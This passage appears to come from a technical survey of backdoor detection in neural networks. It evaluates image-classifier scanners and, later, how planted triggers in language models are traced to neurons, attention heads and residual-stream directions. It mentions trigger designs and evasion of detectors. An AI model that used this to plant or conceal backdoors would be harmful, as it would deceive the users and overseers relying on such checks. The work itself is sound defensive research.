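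The analyst doesn't know the target class, so they repeat the test for every class and get one accuracy curve for each. The test makes no assumption about the trigger's size or shape because it never reconstructs the trigger. But it doesn't check whether any real input could produce such high activations.

#### A classifier that reads the curves

The steepness of the curves also depends on the network's architecture and number of classes, so a fixed cut-off would be unreliable. Sikka and colleagues instead train a second network to classify the curves. It converts each class's curve into a list of features and keeps the largest value of each feature across the classes, so the result doesn't depend on the order of the classes and the detector accepts any number of them. A final layer turns these largest values into a score. The researchers average the scores of five detectors trained with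 different random seeds.

Training the detector requires a large collection of networks already labelled as clean or backdoored, including hundreds of backdoored examples. The researchers used 80% of each collection for training, 10% for choosing settings and 10% for testing, and repeated this with five random splits. Once the detector is trained, an analyst needs only clean images to scan a new network.

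#### What the concentration theorem assumes

Sikka and colleagues also offer a theorem to explain why a backdoor should depend on few neurons. According to the theorem, training a backdoored network to be robust concentrates the attributions, which here are the last layer's weights, on a small set of trigger features.

Take two classes, labelled c = 1 and c = −1. Let z_i be the activations of the last hidden layer and w_i their weights. The loss is g(−c Σ z_i w_i), where g is a function that never decreases, so a higher score for the correct class never increases the loss. If a disturbance can change every activation by up to δ, the worst one lowers that score by δ Σ |w_i|. Robust training therefore minimises

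g(δ Σ |w_i| − c Σ z_i w_i).

A step of gradient descent changes w_i in proportion to

g′ · (c z_i − δ sgn(w_i)),

where g′ is the slope of g and sgn(w_i) is the sign of the weight. When c = 1, a positive weight grows if the activation exceeds δ and shrinks if it doesn't. With δ = 0.5, a trigger feature with an activation of 2 gains weight and one with an activation of 0.3 loses it. After many steps only the stronger features are left.

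For this argument, the researchers assume that the attacker trains against worst-case disturbances, reasoning that a useful trigger has to survive small changes in the real world. But BadNets and other ordinary poisoning attacks include no such training, and a network can tolerate small changes without it. The researchers also treat the activations as fixed while the weights change, although training changes both.

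Even if the assumptions hold, the step removes weak features without limiting the number of strong ones. For example, thirty trigger neurons, each with an activation of 2, would all gain weight. The same calculation applies to clean images if the network is trained to be robust on them, so the features of ordinary classes would become concentrated too. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect few trigger neurons, though not necessarily fewer than an ordinary class would use.

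#### Results on four collections

The researchers tested the method on one collection of networks that classify digits and three collections from the TrojAI programme, which the US research agency IARPA runs with the standards institute NIST. The programme publishes networks in numbered rounds. Those in the first three rounds classify artificial traffic signs placed on photographs of roads, and half of them have backdoors. The table shows the AUC of the detector that uses integrated gradients and processes the curves with a Transformer. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

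| Collection | Networks | Variety | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 810 | 3 small architectures, 2 kinds of patch | 0.95 |
| TrojAI Round 1 | 1,000 | 3 architectures, 5 classes, polygon triggers, attacks on all classes | 0.89 |
| TrojAI Round 2 | 1,104 | 23 architectures, 5 to 25 classes, polygons or photo filters, attacks on 1, 2 or all classes | 0.75 |
| TrojAI Round 3 | 1,008 | As Round 2, with adversarial training | 0.72 |

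Detection became harder as the networks became more varied. Adversarial training, which trains a network on deliberately altered inputs, did not help, although the theorem might suggest that it would. The AUC with gradient times activation fell from 0.76 in Round 2 to 0.66 in Round 3. Sikka and colleagues think adversarial training makes simple attribution methods worse at finding ghost neurons.

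The researchers claim a consistent gain of 10% over earlier methods, but their strongest competitor, Cassandra, did about equally well on every collection except Round 2, where the difference was large. Cassandra looks for a single noise pattern that changes the network's answer on many images. It scored 0.97, 0.88, 0.59 and 0.71 on the four collections. The researchers wrote their own version of Cassandra because its code wasn't public.

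The number of attacked classes affected detection the most. When a convolutional network was used to classify the curves, the AUC for Round 2's backdoored networks was 0.55 if the trigger affected one class, which is barely better than guessing. It was 0.63 for two classes and 0.95 for all classes. If a patch is meant to change only how stop signs are classified, the network has to learn to ignore it on every other sign, so a neuron that detects the patch alone isn't enough. Part of the backdoor may then depend on a combination of features that clean images rarely contain.

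Polygon triggers were easier to detect than photo filters, with AUCs of 0.83 and 0.65. The AUC was 0.78 for networks with a poisoning rate of at least 29% and 0.62 for those with a lower rate. Most of the attacks described so far used rates below 29%. The method may therefore do even worse against an attacker who poisons 1% of the data.

### CatchBackdoor

CatchBackdoor, a detection method by Jin and colleagues, combines neuron contribution with activation frequency. It measures a neuron's contribution by the loss gradient, which, as derived earlier, is largest when the network is confidently wrong.

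The method starts from a clean image and selects the three neurons with the highest contributions in each convolutional layer. These neurons, linked from layer to layer, form a neural path. The method then changes the image to increase the contributions of the neurons on the path, finds the new path, and repeats this for about 30 rounds. The researchers call this fuzzing, a term from software testing for feeding a program altered inputs until it fails.

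At the end, the method counts how often each neuron appeared on the stored paths and keeps the most frequent ones in each layer, now including the fully connected layers. A neuron on the path in 24 of 30 rounds has a frequency of 80% and takes precedence over one that had the highest contribution in one round and never appeared again. This frequency measures how often the method selected a neuron across altered versions of a seed, so it can't be compared with the share of ordinary images that activate the neuron.

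The selected neurons form what Jin and colleagues call the critical trojan path. The gradient of this path with respect to the pixels gives a reconstructed trigger, which the method usually adds to the seed at half strength. After doing this for N seeds, it computes the label change rate,

LCR = max_c n_c / N,

where n_c is the number of altered images that the network assigns to class c. If more than 50% go to one class, the method flags the network and reports that class as the likely target. With ten classes, an even spread would give a rate of 10%.

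The derivation of the loss gradient suggests why this might work. Raising the gradient steers an image towards something that the network confidently misclassifies. Different images may lead to different wrong answers in a clean network, whereas the trigger in a backdoored network produces the same wrong answer for almost any starting image. A natural backdoor could also do this, and the method can't distinguish it from a deliberately inserted one.

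The researchers state as a proposition that the paths converge, but they support it with experiments instead of a proof. In one example, the seed was a handwritten 0 and the backdoor's target was 9. In the eighth round, the top neuron in the fifth layer changed from number 68 to number 3, but the network still answered "0". By the thirtieth round, the top neuron in every layer was the same as with the real trigger, and the network answered "9".

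They also measured the overlap between the paths for five attacks on a digit network, dividing the number of neurons on both paths by the number on at least one. The overlap levelled off at about 0.6 after 35 rounds, whether the seed was a digit, random noise or an image from another dataset. At that level, two paths with ten neurons each would share about seven or eight.

#### Testing the neurons and paths

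Jin and colleagues examined the top neuron in the second-to-last layer of six randomly chosen networks with a poisoning rate of 10%. They gave each network 100 clean images, 100 images with the real trigger and 100 with a reconstructed one. The neuron's activation and activation frequency were both much higher on images with the real trigger than on clean images, and slightly higher still on images with a reconstructed trigger. The size and position of the real trigger made little difference.

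This result directly supports the idea that backdoor neurons activate more strongly and more often when the trigger is present. But all six networks had a backdoor, so the comparison doesn't show how the top neuron of a clean network would respond to the same patches. It also covers only the neuron with the highest contribution, which is the most likely to show a large difference.

In another experiment, they tested whether a path controls the network's answer. They set the neurons on the top path of an image's own class to zero and gave the neurons on another class's path, one per layer, the values they have for that class. In a digit network tested with 500 clean images, the answer changed to the new class on 96.6% of images when that class was 1, 94.2% when it was 5 and 86.2% when it was 9. When the researchers chose the replacement path at random, the rate was about 10%, roughly what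 guessing among ten classes would give.

The control shows that it matters which neurons are on the path, though activity-matched neurons would make a stricter control than random ones. But the digits 1, 5 and 9 were ordinary classes, and the experiment used no trigger or attacker-chosen target. Every class seems to have a path that can produce its label, so finding such a path isn't evidence of a backdoor. A backdoored network might differ in that the search keeps reaching the same path from unrelated seeds.

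#### Detection results

In their main test, Jin and colleagues used 50 clean networks and 50 that had been backdoored by three attacks, with poisoning rates of 10 to 30%. They generated 1,000 altered images and report that label change rates were below 50% for clean networks and much higher for most backdoored ones. At thresholds between 40 and 60%, the AUC was usually above 0.9.

Each threshold has its own AUC. For a yes-or-no rule, the AUC is the average of the share of backdoored networks that the rule flags and the share of clean networks that it passes. An AUC of 0.9 could therefore mean 90% detection with 10% false alarms, or 80% detection with no false alarms.

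The researchers then tried a wider range of attacks on seven networks and report that CatchBackdoor detected every backdoored one, though some only narrowly. For an attack designed to evade detection, the label change rate on VGG16, a fairly deep image network, was 54.8%. They also treat a higher label change rate as a sign of a better detector, but the comparison includes only backdoored networks, so a method that forced most images into one class in every network would score very well.

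CatchBackdoor handled large triggers better than competing methods. In a CIFAR-10 network, its rate fell from 93.6% for a trigger of 3 by 3 pixels to 70.2% for one of 22 by 22, which covers almost half the image. Neural Cleanse already failed at 10 by 10. CatchBackdoor can also work without any data, since its rates ranged from 60% to 90% across four attacks and three networks when it started from random noise instead of clean images.

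It did worse on clean-label attacks, in which the poisoned images keep their correct labels. On a small digit network under one such attack, its rate was 82.0%, compared with 86.8% for the rival method K-Arm. The researchers suggest that in these attacks the path they find is more weakly connected to the target label. The rate was also lower in deeper networks, averaging about 76% on VGG19. The researchers attribute this to redundancy, because the neurons on the path may not stand out from others that do the same job.

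Backdoors with several targets cause a more basic problem because the altered images are split among classes. If a third go to each of three targets, no class can exceed 50%. CatchBackdoor missed Marksman, an attack that lets the attacker choose any target class, while two other methods narrowly detected it with rates of 54.0% and 56.2%. CatchBackdoor did better when each class had one fixed target, because Jin and colleagues could look for a path for each target separately.

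### Large weights that contribute little

Li and colleagues use their finding that backdoor filters have large weights to test whole networks for backdoors. In a clean network trained with weight decay, filters with larger weights should tend to matter more on clean images. A backdoor filter breaks this pattern if it keeps large weights but matters only on poisoned images.

The method measures a filter's size by the L2 norm of its weights θ. It estimates the filter's contribution to the ordinary task as the rise in the clean loss L if the filter were removed, using a straight-line approximation,

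−θ · ∂L/∂θ.

In a network with batch normalisation, the analyst has to keep the stored means and variances fixed when computing this estimate. If the layer recalculates them from the current images, scaling a filter has no effect on the output, so the estimate is zero for every filter.

The method takes the absolute value of the estimate, rescales both measures within each layer, and computes Spearman's rank correlation,

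ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of filters and d is the difference between a filter's two ranks. If five filters have the same order by size and by contribution, ρ is 1. Now suppose that the largest filter serves only the backdoor and contributes least to the ordinary task, while the other four keep their order. Four filters then have a rank difference of 1 and one has a difference of 4, so Σ d² is 20 and ρ is 0. In a layer of 512 filters, the same change would lower ρ only from 1 to 0.988. One backdoor filter is easy to overlook this way, whereas the ghost-neuron method works best when a backdoor uses only a few neurons.

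The correlation also varies from one clean network to another, and the analyst usually has no clean version of the suspect network for comparison. Li and colleagues therefore compare the network with an altered copy of itself. They train the copy for 20 epochs to do worse on clean images while also shrinking its weights. In a clean network, they argue, this reduces the weights at about the same rate everywhere, so the correlation survives. In a backdoored network, the weights that serve clean images shrink faster than those that serve the trigger, and the correlation weakens. The method flags the network if

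ρ_after / ρ_before ≤ 0.2.

A fall from 0.6 to 0.1 would count as a backdoor, while a fall from 0.6 to 0.4 would not.

The method detected 98% of backdoored networks on average across six attacks. It detected every network whose trigger was a fixed patch, a blended image or slight warping, 95.5% of those with a clean-label attack, and 92.5% of those with a different trigger for each image. Neural Cleanse averaged 51%. However, Li and colleagues give no separate false-alarm rate for clean networks, and a test that flagged every network would reach 100% by the same measure.

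They acknowledge that the method works less well when the poisoning rate is 1% or less, because the backdoor neurons then look more like ordinary ones. An attacker could also distort its results by rescaling neurons, as described earlier.

### Reconstructing the trigger-activated change

Iwahana and colleagues estimate the trigger-activated change in the last hidden layer from clean images alone. They assume that a trigger shifts the activations only as far as necessary, so they look for the smallest shift that would make the model assign every clean image to a given class.

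Let h_i be the activations for clean image i, and let w_k be the weights from the layer to the logit of class k. Leaving out the biases, as they do, the method finds the vector s_k that minimises

½ ‖s_k‖²

subject to

(w_k − w_j) · (h_i + s_k) ≥ 0

for every image i and every other class j. In words, class k must at least tie with every rival on every image after the same shift. For each rival, only the image on which it has the largest lead over class k matters, so the number of constraints falls to one per rival. A solution is guaranteed if the layer has more neurons than there are rivals and the differences between the weight vectors are independent of one another.

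With two classes, the answer has a simple form. Let v = w_k − w_j and let m be the rival's largest lead. Then

s_k = m v / ‖v‖²,

and its length is m / ‖v‖. In the four-neuron example, the weights on "tabby cat" were 0.2, −0.4, 3.0 and 0.5. Suppose that all the weights on "dog" are zero and that "dog" leads by at most 6. The smallest shift is then about 0.13, −0.25, 1.90 and 0.32, with a length of 1.95. Most of it falls on the third neuron, the one that really detects the trigger. If that neuron's weight were 0.4 instead of 3.0, the length would be 7.7. A backdoor can thus make its target class reachable with an unusually small shift.

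The method computes this length for every class and standardises the results by subtracting their mean and dividing by their standard deviation. A class whose length is far below the mean is the suspected target. The researchers tested one clean network and six backdoored ones on each of three datasets.

| Dataset | Clean network, lowest class | Backdoored networks, lowest class | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
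| CIFAR-10 | −1.48 | −2.92 to −2.35 | −2.0 |
| Traffic signs | −1.52 | −4.65 to −2.66 | −2.0 |
| Tiny ImageNet | −2.45 | −6.85 to −4.18 | −3.5 |

The lowest class was the real target in all 18 backdoored networks. In a CIFAR-10 network, the reconstructed shift also correlated strongly with the true trigger-activated change.

One clean network per dataset is too few to estimate how often the test raises a false alarm. If the lengths for the ten CIFAR-10 classes followed a bell curve, about 18% of clean networks would have at least one value below −2.0 by chance. The actual rate may be lower, since the lowest of 43 values in the clean traffic-sign network was −1.52, which suggests that very low values are rarer than a bell curve would predict. The threshold also has to suit the number of classes, since the CIFAR-10 threshold would have flagged the clean Tiny ImageNet network.

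The shift may not always be as small as the method assumes. Iwahana and colleagues argue that triggers change the input very little to go unnoticed, but a small patch can produce a large change inside a network, as it did in Wang and colleagues' traffic-sign network. The method also assumes a single target class. If half of the classes were targets with equally short shifts and the other half had equally long ones, every target would be only one standard deviation below the mean.

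To remove the backdoor, the researchers fine-tuned each network to give the correct label even after the shift for the suspected class was applied. The average attack success rate fell from nearly 100% to 2.4% on CIFAR-10, 2.4% on traffic signs and 0.4% on Tiny ImageNet. Successful removal is weak evidence that the identified class was the target, because the rates still fell to 4.7%, 4.2% and 3.9% when the researchers used the shift for a randomly chosen class at each step of training. Using the right class did preserve more accuracy on CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet.

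### From a score to a verdict

Just as a detector of triggered inputs raises mostly false alarms when triggers are rare, a scanner can flag mostly clean models when backdoors are rare. Suppose that 1% of the models in a public collection have one, and a scanner detects 90% of backdoored models with false alarms on 10% of clean ones. Among 10,000 models, 100 have a backdoor and the scanner flags 90 of them. It also flags 990 of the 9,900 clean models. A flagged model has a backdoor with a probability of only

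90 / (90 + 990) = 8.3%.

In general, if π is the share of models with a backdoor, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the probability is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)f).

If half of the models had backdoors, as in the first three TrojAI rounds, about 90% of the models the same scanner flagged would have backdoors. A scanner can therefore look much more reliable on a test collection like this than it would be on ordinary downloaded models.

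The ghost-neuron detector would probably do worse than the scanner in this example on varied networks. If the scores of clean and backdoored networks follow bell curves of equal width, catching 90% of backdoored networks while falsely flagging 10% of clean ones requires an AUC of about 0.965. At the AUC of 0.72 from Round 3, the detector would catch only about 32% of backdoored networks with the same false-alarm rate. If 1% of networks had backdoors, about 3% of flagged networks would have one.

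Reducing false alarms helps more than detecting a few additional backdoors. In the example, raising detection from 90 to 100% increases the probability that a flagged model has a backdoor from 8.3 to 9.2%. Lowering the false-alarm rate from 10 to 0.9% increases it to about 50%. But showing that the rate is that low requires testing many clean models. If a scanner raises no false alarms on 50 clean models, the true rate could still be almost 6% at the 95% confidence level. Lowering this limit to 0.9% would take about 330 clean models without a false alarm.

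If a second scanner with the same error rates also flags the model, and its errors are independent of the first scanner's, the probability that the model has a backdoor rises from 8.3% to 45%. However, two scanners that both search for a pattern that changes the model's answer may respond to the same natural backdoor, in which case their agreement adds much less evidence.

Jin and colleagues scanned 200 public models, 100 that classify people's age and 100 that classify gender. CatchBackdoor, ABS and Neural Cleanse all produced high label change rates for the same three models, which were two age classifiers and one gender classifier. Most of the other models had low rates. The researchers conclude that the three models are likely to have backdoors, planted or natural. They also conclude that CatchBackdoor is more accurate than the other two methods because its rates were usually the highest.

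Nobody knows which of the 200 models have backdoors, so the scan can't show which scanner is most accurate. A scanner that flags more models could be finding more backdoors or raising more false alarms. Even if every model were clean, a false-alarm rate of 1.5% would produce three flags on average, and tests on 50 clean models can't rule out a rate that low. The three flagged models deserve further testing, for example to see whether the reconstructed patterns also work on other models trained on the same data.

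A low score is reassuring mainly because backdoors are assumed to be rare. In the example, ten of the 8,920 models that pass the scan have a backdoor, or about 0.1%. This figure holds only if the scanner works as well on the backdoors in circulation as on those in its tests. Attackers can also design backdoors to weaken the signals that these methods measure. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, some backdoors are provably undetectable by any efficient test.

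## Applying the measurements to language models

A language model represents text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or parts of words, and scores every token in its vocabulary by how likely it is to come next. Most current language models are transformers. Each layer of a transformer has attention heads, which copy information from one token to another, and a feed-forward block, which processes each token separately. "Neuron" usually means one unit inside the feed-forward block, though some studies use the word more broadly.

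### Counting activations token by token

A neuron in a transformer has a separate activation for every token, so its activation frequency is the share of tokens on which it is active. A short trigger has little effect on this frequency. Suppose each prompt has 500 tokens and a neuron activates only on the last token of the trigger. The neuron activates in every triggered prompt, but its frequency on those prompts is only 0.2%. If 1% of prompts contain the trigger, its frequency over all tokens is 0.002%.

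Counting prompts instead of tokens has the opposite problem. A neuron that activates at random on 0.5% of tokens activates at least once in 92% of 500-token prompts. An analyst who knows the trigger can avoid both problems by measuring activations at one chosen position. *LLM Forensics* (Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues, 2026) uses the trigger's last token, which is the first position with access to the whole trigger in a model that processes text from left to right.

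The threshold also matters more than with ReLU. Many transformers use smooth functions such as SiLU, which multiplies the pre-activation z by 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A pre-activation of −1 gives −0.27, and one of −5 gives −0.03. If any nonzero value counted as active, nearly every neuron would be active on every token. Many recent models also multiply the result by a second number that can be negative, so a large negative activation can affect the output as much as a large positive one. The analyst then has to set a threshold on the activation's absolute value and report that threshold with the frequency.

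### What a neuron adds to the next-token score

The layers of a transformer share a running sum called the residual stream. At each token it is a list of several thousand numbers, and each layer adds its own output to it:

h_l = h_{l−1} + F_l(h_{l−1}),

where h_l is the stream after layer l and F_l is what the layer computes. A feed-forward neuron j with activation a_j adds a_j o_j, where o_j is a fixed list of output weights. After the last layer, the model multiplies the stream by a list of weights u_t for each token t to get that token's logit. If nothing happened in between, the neuron's direct contribution to the logit would be a_j (o_j · u_t).

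Most models normalise the stream before this last step. A common version divides the stream by its root mean square r and multiplies each entry i by a learned constant g_i, so the direct contribution becomes

c_j(t) = (a_j / r) Σ_i o_ji g_i u_ti.

If the activation is 4, the sum is 0.5 and r is 2, the neuron adds 1.0 to the logit. If other neurons make the stream larger and r rises to 4, the same neuron adds only 0.5. Removing a neuron also changes r, which changes the contribution of everything else in the stream, so the effect of ablation can differ from c_j(t) even in the last layer.

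For a neuron in an earlier layer, the formula leaves out what later layers do with its output, such as amplifying it, cancelling it or turning it into something else. A neuron in layer 5 of 32 that detects a trigger might add nothing directly to the attacker's chosen word and still be necessary for the backdoor, because a neuron in layer 31 responds to its signal. Gradient times activation includes these indirect effects, subject to the errors described earlier.

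Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, used the direct contribution to study neurons that detect particular tokens. They multiplied each neuron's output weights by the weights for every token in the vocabulary and examined the tokens with the highest and lowest results. One neuron that detects "weather" raises the scores of "patterns" and "conditions" and lowers that of "weather" itself. More than 80% of the token detectors lower the scores of the tokens they detect. A neuron that detects a trigger word might therefore mainly suppress that word and have no visible link to the attacker's output.

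### Rare, constant and enormous activations in clean models

Voita and colleagues studied clean OPT models with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. These models use ReLU, so a neuron is either active or outputs exactly zero. On more than 20 million tokens from varied sources, over 70% of the neurons in some layers of the largest model never activated. These dead neurons were all in the first half of the network.

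Voita and colleagues couldn't tell whether the neurons that never activated on their data can't activate at all or respond only to patterns too rare to appear in it. A neuron that detects a secret trigger would also stay at zero on data without the trigger, so dormancy is very weak evidence of a backdoor in a model like the one they studied.

Highly specific neurons are also normal. The researchers called a neuron a token detector if it activated at least 95% of the time when any of up to five tokens appeared, and if those tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activations. The largest model had 5,351 token detectors, most of which detected variants of a single word, such as "school", "School" and "schools". A neuron that activates only on one odd word is therefore unremarkable unless an intervention links it to the attacker's output.

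Some neurons respond to a token's position, regardless of the text. Some of these activate at every position within a certain range and never outside it. If an analyst adds a trigger to the end of a prompt and compares the last token with and without the trigger, these neurons' activations may differ only because the last token's position has changed. Adding a harmless phrase with the same number of tokens to the clean prompt removes this difference.

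Some activations are both nearly constant and very large. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, looked for entries of the residual stream that exceed 100 and are at least about 1,000 times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, at most four of the roughly 40,000 entries for a short sentence met both criteria. The largest was about 2,600, while the median was 0.2. These large entries always appeared in the same two dimensions of the residual stream, at the first token and the first full stop or line break.

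The researchers then replaced these few values in the layer where they first appear. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia text, which is lower when the model predicts the text better, and average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning tests.

| Massive activations | LLaMA2-7B perplexity | LLaMA2-7B accuracy | LLaMA2-13B perplexity | LLaMA2-13B accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
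| Set to zero | Infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to their mean | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Setting the same number of median-sized activations to zero did no harm. The massive ones matter because the model relies on a large constant value there, and their small variations between texts make almost no difference. However, *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs* (2025) later found that zeroing massive activations badly damages some models but barely affects others, such as Falcon-2-11B.

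These values are in the residual stream but come from the feed-forward neurons. *House of Cards* (2024), which mainly studied Llama-3-8B, traces them to the intermediate values of a feed-forward block. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) also finds that they emerge in one layer, and that the affected token then keeps a very similar pattern of activations across varied inputs.

An analyst who ranks activations in a clean model by raw size, or by the damage from setting each one to zero, may therefore put these values at the top. The values can also mislead an analyst who studies attention, because attention heads concentrate on the tokens that carry them, as Sun and colleagues found.

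### Counting activations outside their normal range

*BadActs* avoids the problem of constant activations by comparing each one with its own range on clean text. It tests classifiers built on BERT, an older transformer, and counts the outputs of each layer as neurons. BERT's base version has 12 layers with 768 outputs each, or 9,216 in total. For each one, the method computes the mean μ_i and standard deviation σ_i on a small clean validation set. The score of a new input x is the share of activations that fall within k standard deviations of their means,

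NAS(x) = (1/n) Σ_i 1[ |a_i(x) − μ_i| ≤ k σ_i ],

where n is the number of activations and 1[·] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The standard choice is k = 3, and a low score suggests a trigger.

The researchers planted four kinds of backdoor with a poisoning rate of 20%. The triggers were rare words such as "cf", a fixed sentence, a sentence structure and a biblical writing style. Across the four triggers and four datasets, the score separated triggered from clean inputs with an average AUC of 0.958, compared with 0.861 for the best earlier method. The lowest of the 16 AUCs was 0.854, for the sentence-structure trigger on a hate-speech dataset.

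The method assumes that each neuron's clean activations follow a bell curve. If they did, a clean input would have about 25 of its 9,216 activations more than three standard deviations from the mean. With other distributions, up to one ninth, or 1,024 activations, could be that far out. The detector can still work if the assumption is wrong, because its cut-off is based on the scores of real clean inputs. For a 20% false alarm rate on clean inputs, for example, the cut-off is the score that 20% of the validation set falls below.

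The results also depend little on k. The average AUC was 0.940 for k = 2, 0.961 for k = 4 and 0.920 for k = 5. Detection was slightly better with k = 4 than with k = 3, even though a bell curve would put fewer than one activation per clean input outside the k = 4 range. Detecting triggers well with several values of k doesn't show that the activations follow a bell curve, though.

When the assumption fails, the method mainly risks missing triggers. Suppose a neuron in a sentiment classifier has activations near 1 on positive reviews and near −1 on negative ones, with a standard deviation of 0.1 around each value. If both kinds of review are equally common, the overall mean is 0 and the overall standard deviation is about 1, so the method accepts anything from −3 to 3. A trigger could raise the activation to 2.5, which is 15 of the smaller standard deviations above the usual value for positive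 reviews, and the method would not count it. Fitting a separate range for each predicted class would catch it.

Massive activations would cause the same problem if someone applied the method to every token in LLaMA2-7B. If an entry is 2,500 on two tokens out of 500 and close to zero on the rest, its standard deviation is about 158, so a trigger could shift the entry by 400 on an ordinary token without moving it outside the range.

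The score also gives every neuron the same weight. One neuron far outside its range lowers the score by only 0.01 percentage points, so the method works best when a trigger disturbs many neurons. Unusual text can also disturb many neurons, and biblical prose might do so even in a clean classifier. Running the same texts through a clean classifier would show how much of the signal comes from the style alone.

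*BadActs* also repairs suspicious inputs by moving their activations back into a range learned from clean data. This left an average attack success rate of 23.9%, compared with 71.2% for the better of two methods that delete suspicious words. The researchers then tried to evade their own defence by training backdoored models to keep triggered activations close to clean ones. This reduced the overall distance between the two, but some neurons still moved far outside their normal range. The training also lowered the share of triggered inputs classified correctly after repair, from 81% to 75% for rare-word triggers and from 57% to 44% for the sentence-structure trigger.

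### Removing neurons and heads

All the studies that trace language-model backdoors to particular components used backdoors planted for research. In most cases, the researchers fine-tuned an existing model on poisoned examples. They also knew the trigger.

In *SafeSeek*, Yu, Fu and colleagues (2026) planted three backdoors in each of two models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. A Latin-sounding phrase made the model refuse requests, the letters "cf" made it produce harmful content, and rewriting the input as poetry made it misclassify news articles. They gave every neuron a switch and trained the switches by gradient descent, rather than scoring neurons one at a time. The training aimed to make the model treat triggered prompts like clean ones while turning off as few neurons as possible. They also counted the outputs of the attention layers as neurons.

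The table shows the results on the kind of data used to plant each backdoor. GSM8K is a test of school mathematics.

| Model | Backdoor | Neurons removed | Attack success before | Attack success after | GSM8K before | GSM8K after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Refusal | 0.42% | 100% | 0% | 72.5% | 72.0% |
| Llama | Harmful content | 0.13% | 90.6% | 5.5% | 72.6% | 70.9% |
| Llama | Wrong label | 0.14% | 100% | 15.2% | 73.8% | 73.3% |
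| Qwen | Refusal | 0.18% | 98.8% | 1.2% | 80.3% | 86.3% |
| Qwen | Harmful content | 0.13% | 85.6% | 6.3% | 86.1% | 82.8% |
| Qwen | Wrong label | 0.08% | 100% | 10.9% | 88.9% | 86.5% |

The poetry backdoor in Llama was the hardest to remove, and it still worked 30.1% of the time on news from another source. The main experiments compare the repaired models with the original and backdoored ones, but not with models that have lost random neurons. The scores on GSM8K and two other general tests at least make widespread damage unlikely. These tests are essential because a simpler way of training the switches also reduced the refusal backdoor's success rate in Llama to 0%, but left the model unusable, with a GSM8K score of zero.

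The researchers also looked for a small set of neurons that could run the refusal backdoor alone. They needed about 1.7% of the neurons in Llama and 6.8% in Qwen. The overlap between this set and the repaired Llama model is also 1.7% of all neurons, so nearly the whole set was still there after the repair. This is evidence against their conclusion that the backdoor is separate from the model's normal abilities. Removing the other 0.42% may have cut a link that the backdoor needs while leaving most of the neurons that carry it out.

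Attention heads can be informative too. Yu and colleagues removed 3.6% of the heads in Llama, and nothing else, which reduced the success rate of the refusal backdoor to 6.6%. *Backdoor Collapse* (2025) ablated single heads in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct by making them attend equally to all tokens. In the layers most important to the backdoor, this cut the attack success rate by 38 to 60%.

*Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks* (2025) reports that triggers cause some attention heads to show very consistent attention patterns. *Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that heads in backdoored models, especially the top 1%, attend more to trigger tokens than to other tokens, while heads in clean models do not. This difference appears only on poisoned inputs, so an analyst without the trigger would miss it.

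A backdoor can also be a direction in the residual stream, meaning a fixed combination of many entries, and no single entry has to stand out. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) finds such a direction for six attacks in two model families. Removing it directly made the models less safe, because it overlaps with the directions that make a model refuse harmful requests. The paper therefore proposes editing the weights to remove the backdoor direction while preserving the part involved in refusal.

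### One backdoor, several kinds of measurement

Three studies used different tools to examine the same backdoors in the Gaperon models, which allows a closer comparison. Gaperon is a family of English–French language models. Its developers, several of whom also co-wrote these studies, planted harmless triggers during pretraining. Three Latin words make the model continue an English text in French, and three others make it switch to German.

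Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, searched for the attention heads involved. They averaged each head's output over texts with the real trigger, inserted that average into runs with a fake Latin trigger of the same length, and measured how much more likely the next word of the French or German continuation became. They then repeated this without triggers, comparing texts that began in French or German with texts that began in English.

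The ten most important heads for the trigger and the ten most important for ordinary language had three to six heads in common, depending on the model and language. By chance, they would almost never share as many as five. The trigger appears to work largely through heads the model already uses to choose a language, so looking only for heads that serve just the backdoor would miss much of the backdoor.

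Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) followed the French trigger through the 8-billion-parameter model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*. Heads in layers 3 to 7 combine the trigger's nine tokens into a signal at its last token. Each head accounts for at most about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together for 20 to 25%. When the nine tokens were shuffled, every head examined had an effect close to zero. The last feed-forward block turns the signal into higher scores for French words, which accounts for about 62% of the effect.

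This backdoor is much less concentrated in single heads than the one in *Backdoor Collapse*. Planting it during pretraining may have spread it out, but the two studies also used different models and interventions.

Kulumba and colleagues also trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads the whole residual stream, to distinguish French from English at each layer. It recognised ordinary French text at every layer, but it classified triggered text as English in most of the middle and late layers. Yet corrupting the stream at the trigger's last token in any of those layers removed the backdoor. A probe for the attacker's output can therefore fail to detect a signal that the output depends on. The researchers suggest that the signal is at right angles to the model's direction for French, but they acknowledge that this direction is poorly defined in many of those layers.

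#### Learned features

Antoun and colleagues looked for the signal with sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild a model's activations from a small number of learned directions, called features:

x̂ = b + Σ_j h_j d_j,

where x̂ is the rebuilt activation, b is a constant, d_j is the direction of feature j and h_j is how active it is. Most h_j are zero for any one token, so an analyst can measure a feature's activation frequency just like a neuron's. The hope is that features are easier to interpret than neurons, which often respond to several unrelated patterns.

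The researchers scored each feature by how well its activity distinguished the trigger's last token from tokens in ordinary text and translation requests. The translation requests control for features that simply represent French or German. The score, called F1, is 1 if a feature is active on every triggered prompt and on no control token.

In layer 15 of the larger model, some features in the attention output, the feed-forward output and the residual stream detected the trigger with an F1 of 1.0. But in one typical run, ablating attention features did not reduce the French trigger's success at all, so a feature can detect the trigger perfectly and have no measurable role in the backdoor. In the strongest run on the residual stream, however, ablating the selected features cut the share of French continuations from 82% to 3%. A similar ablation for German cut the share from 92% to zero.

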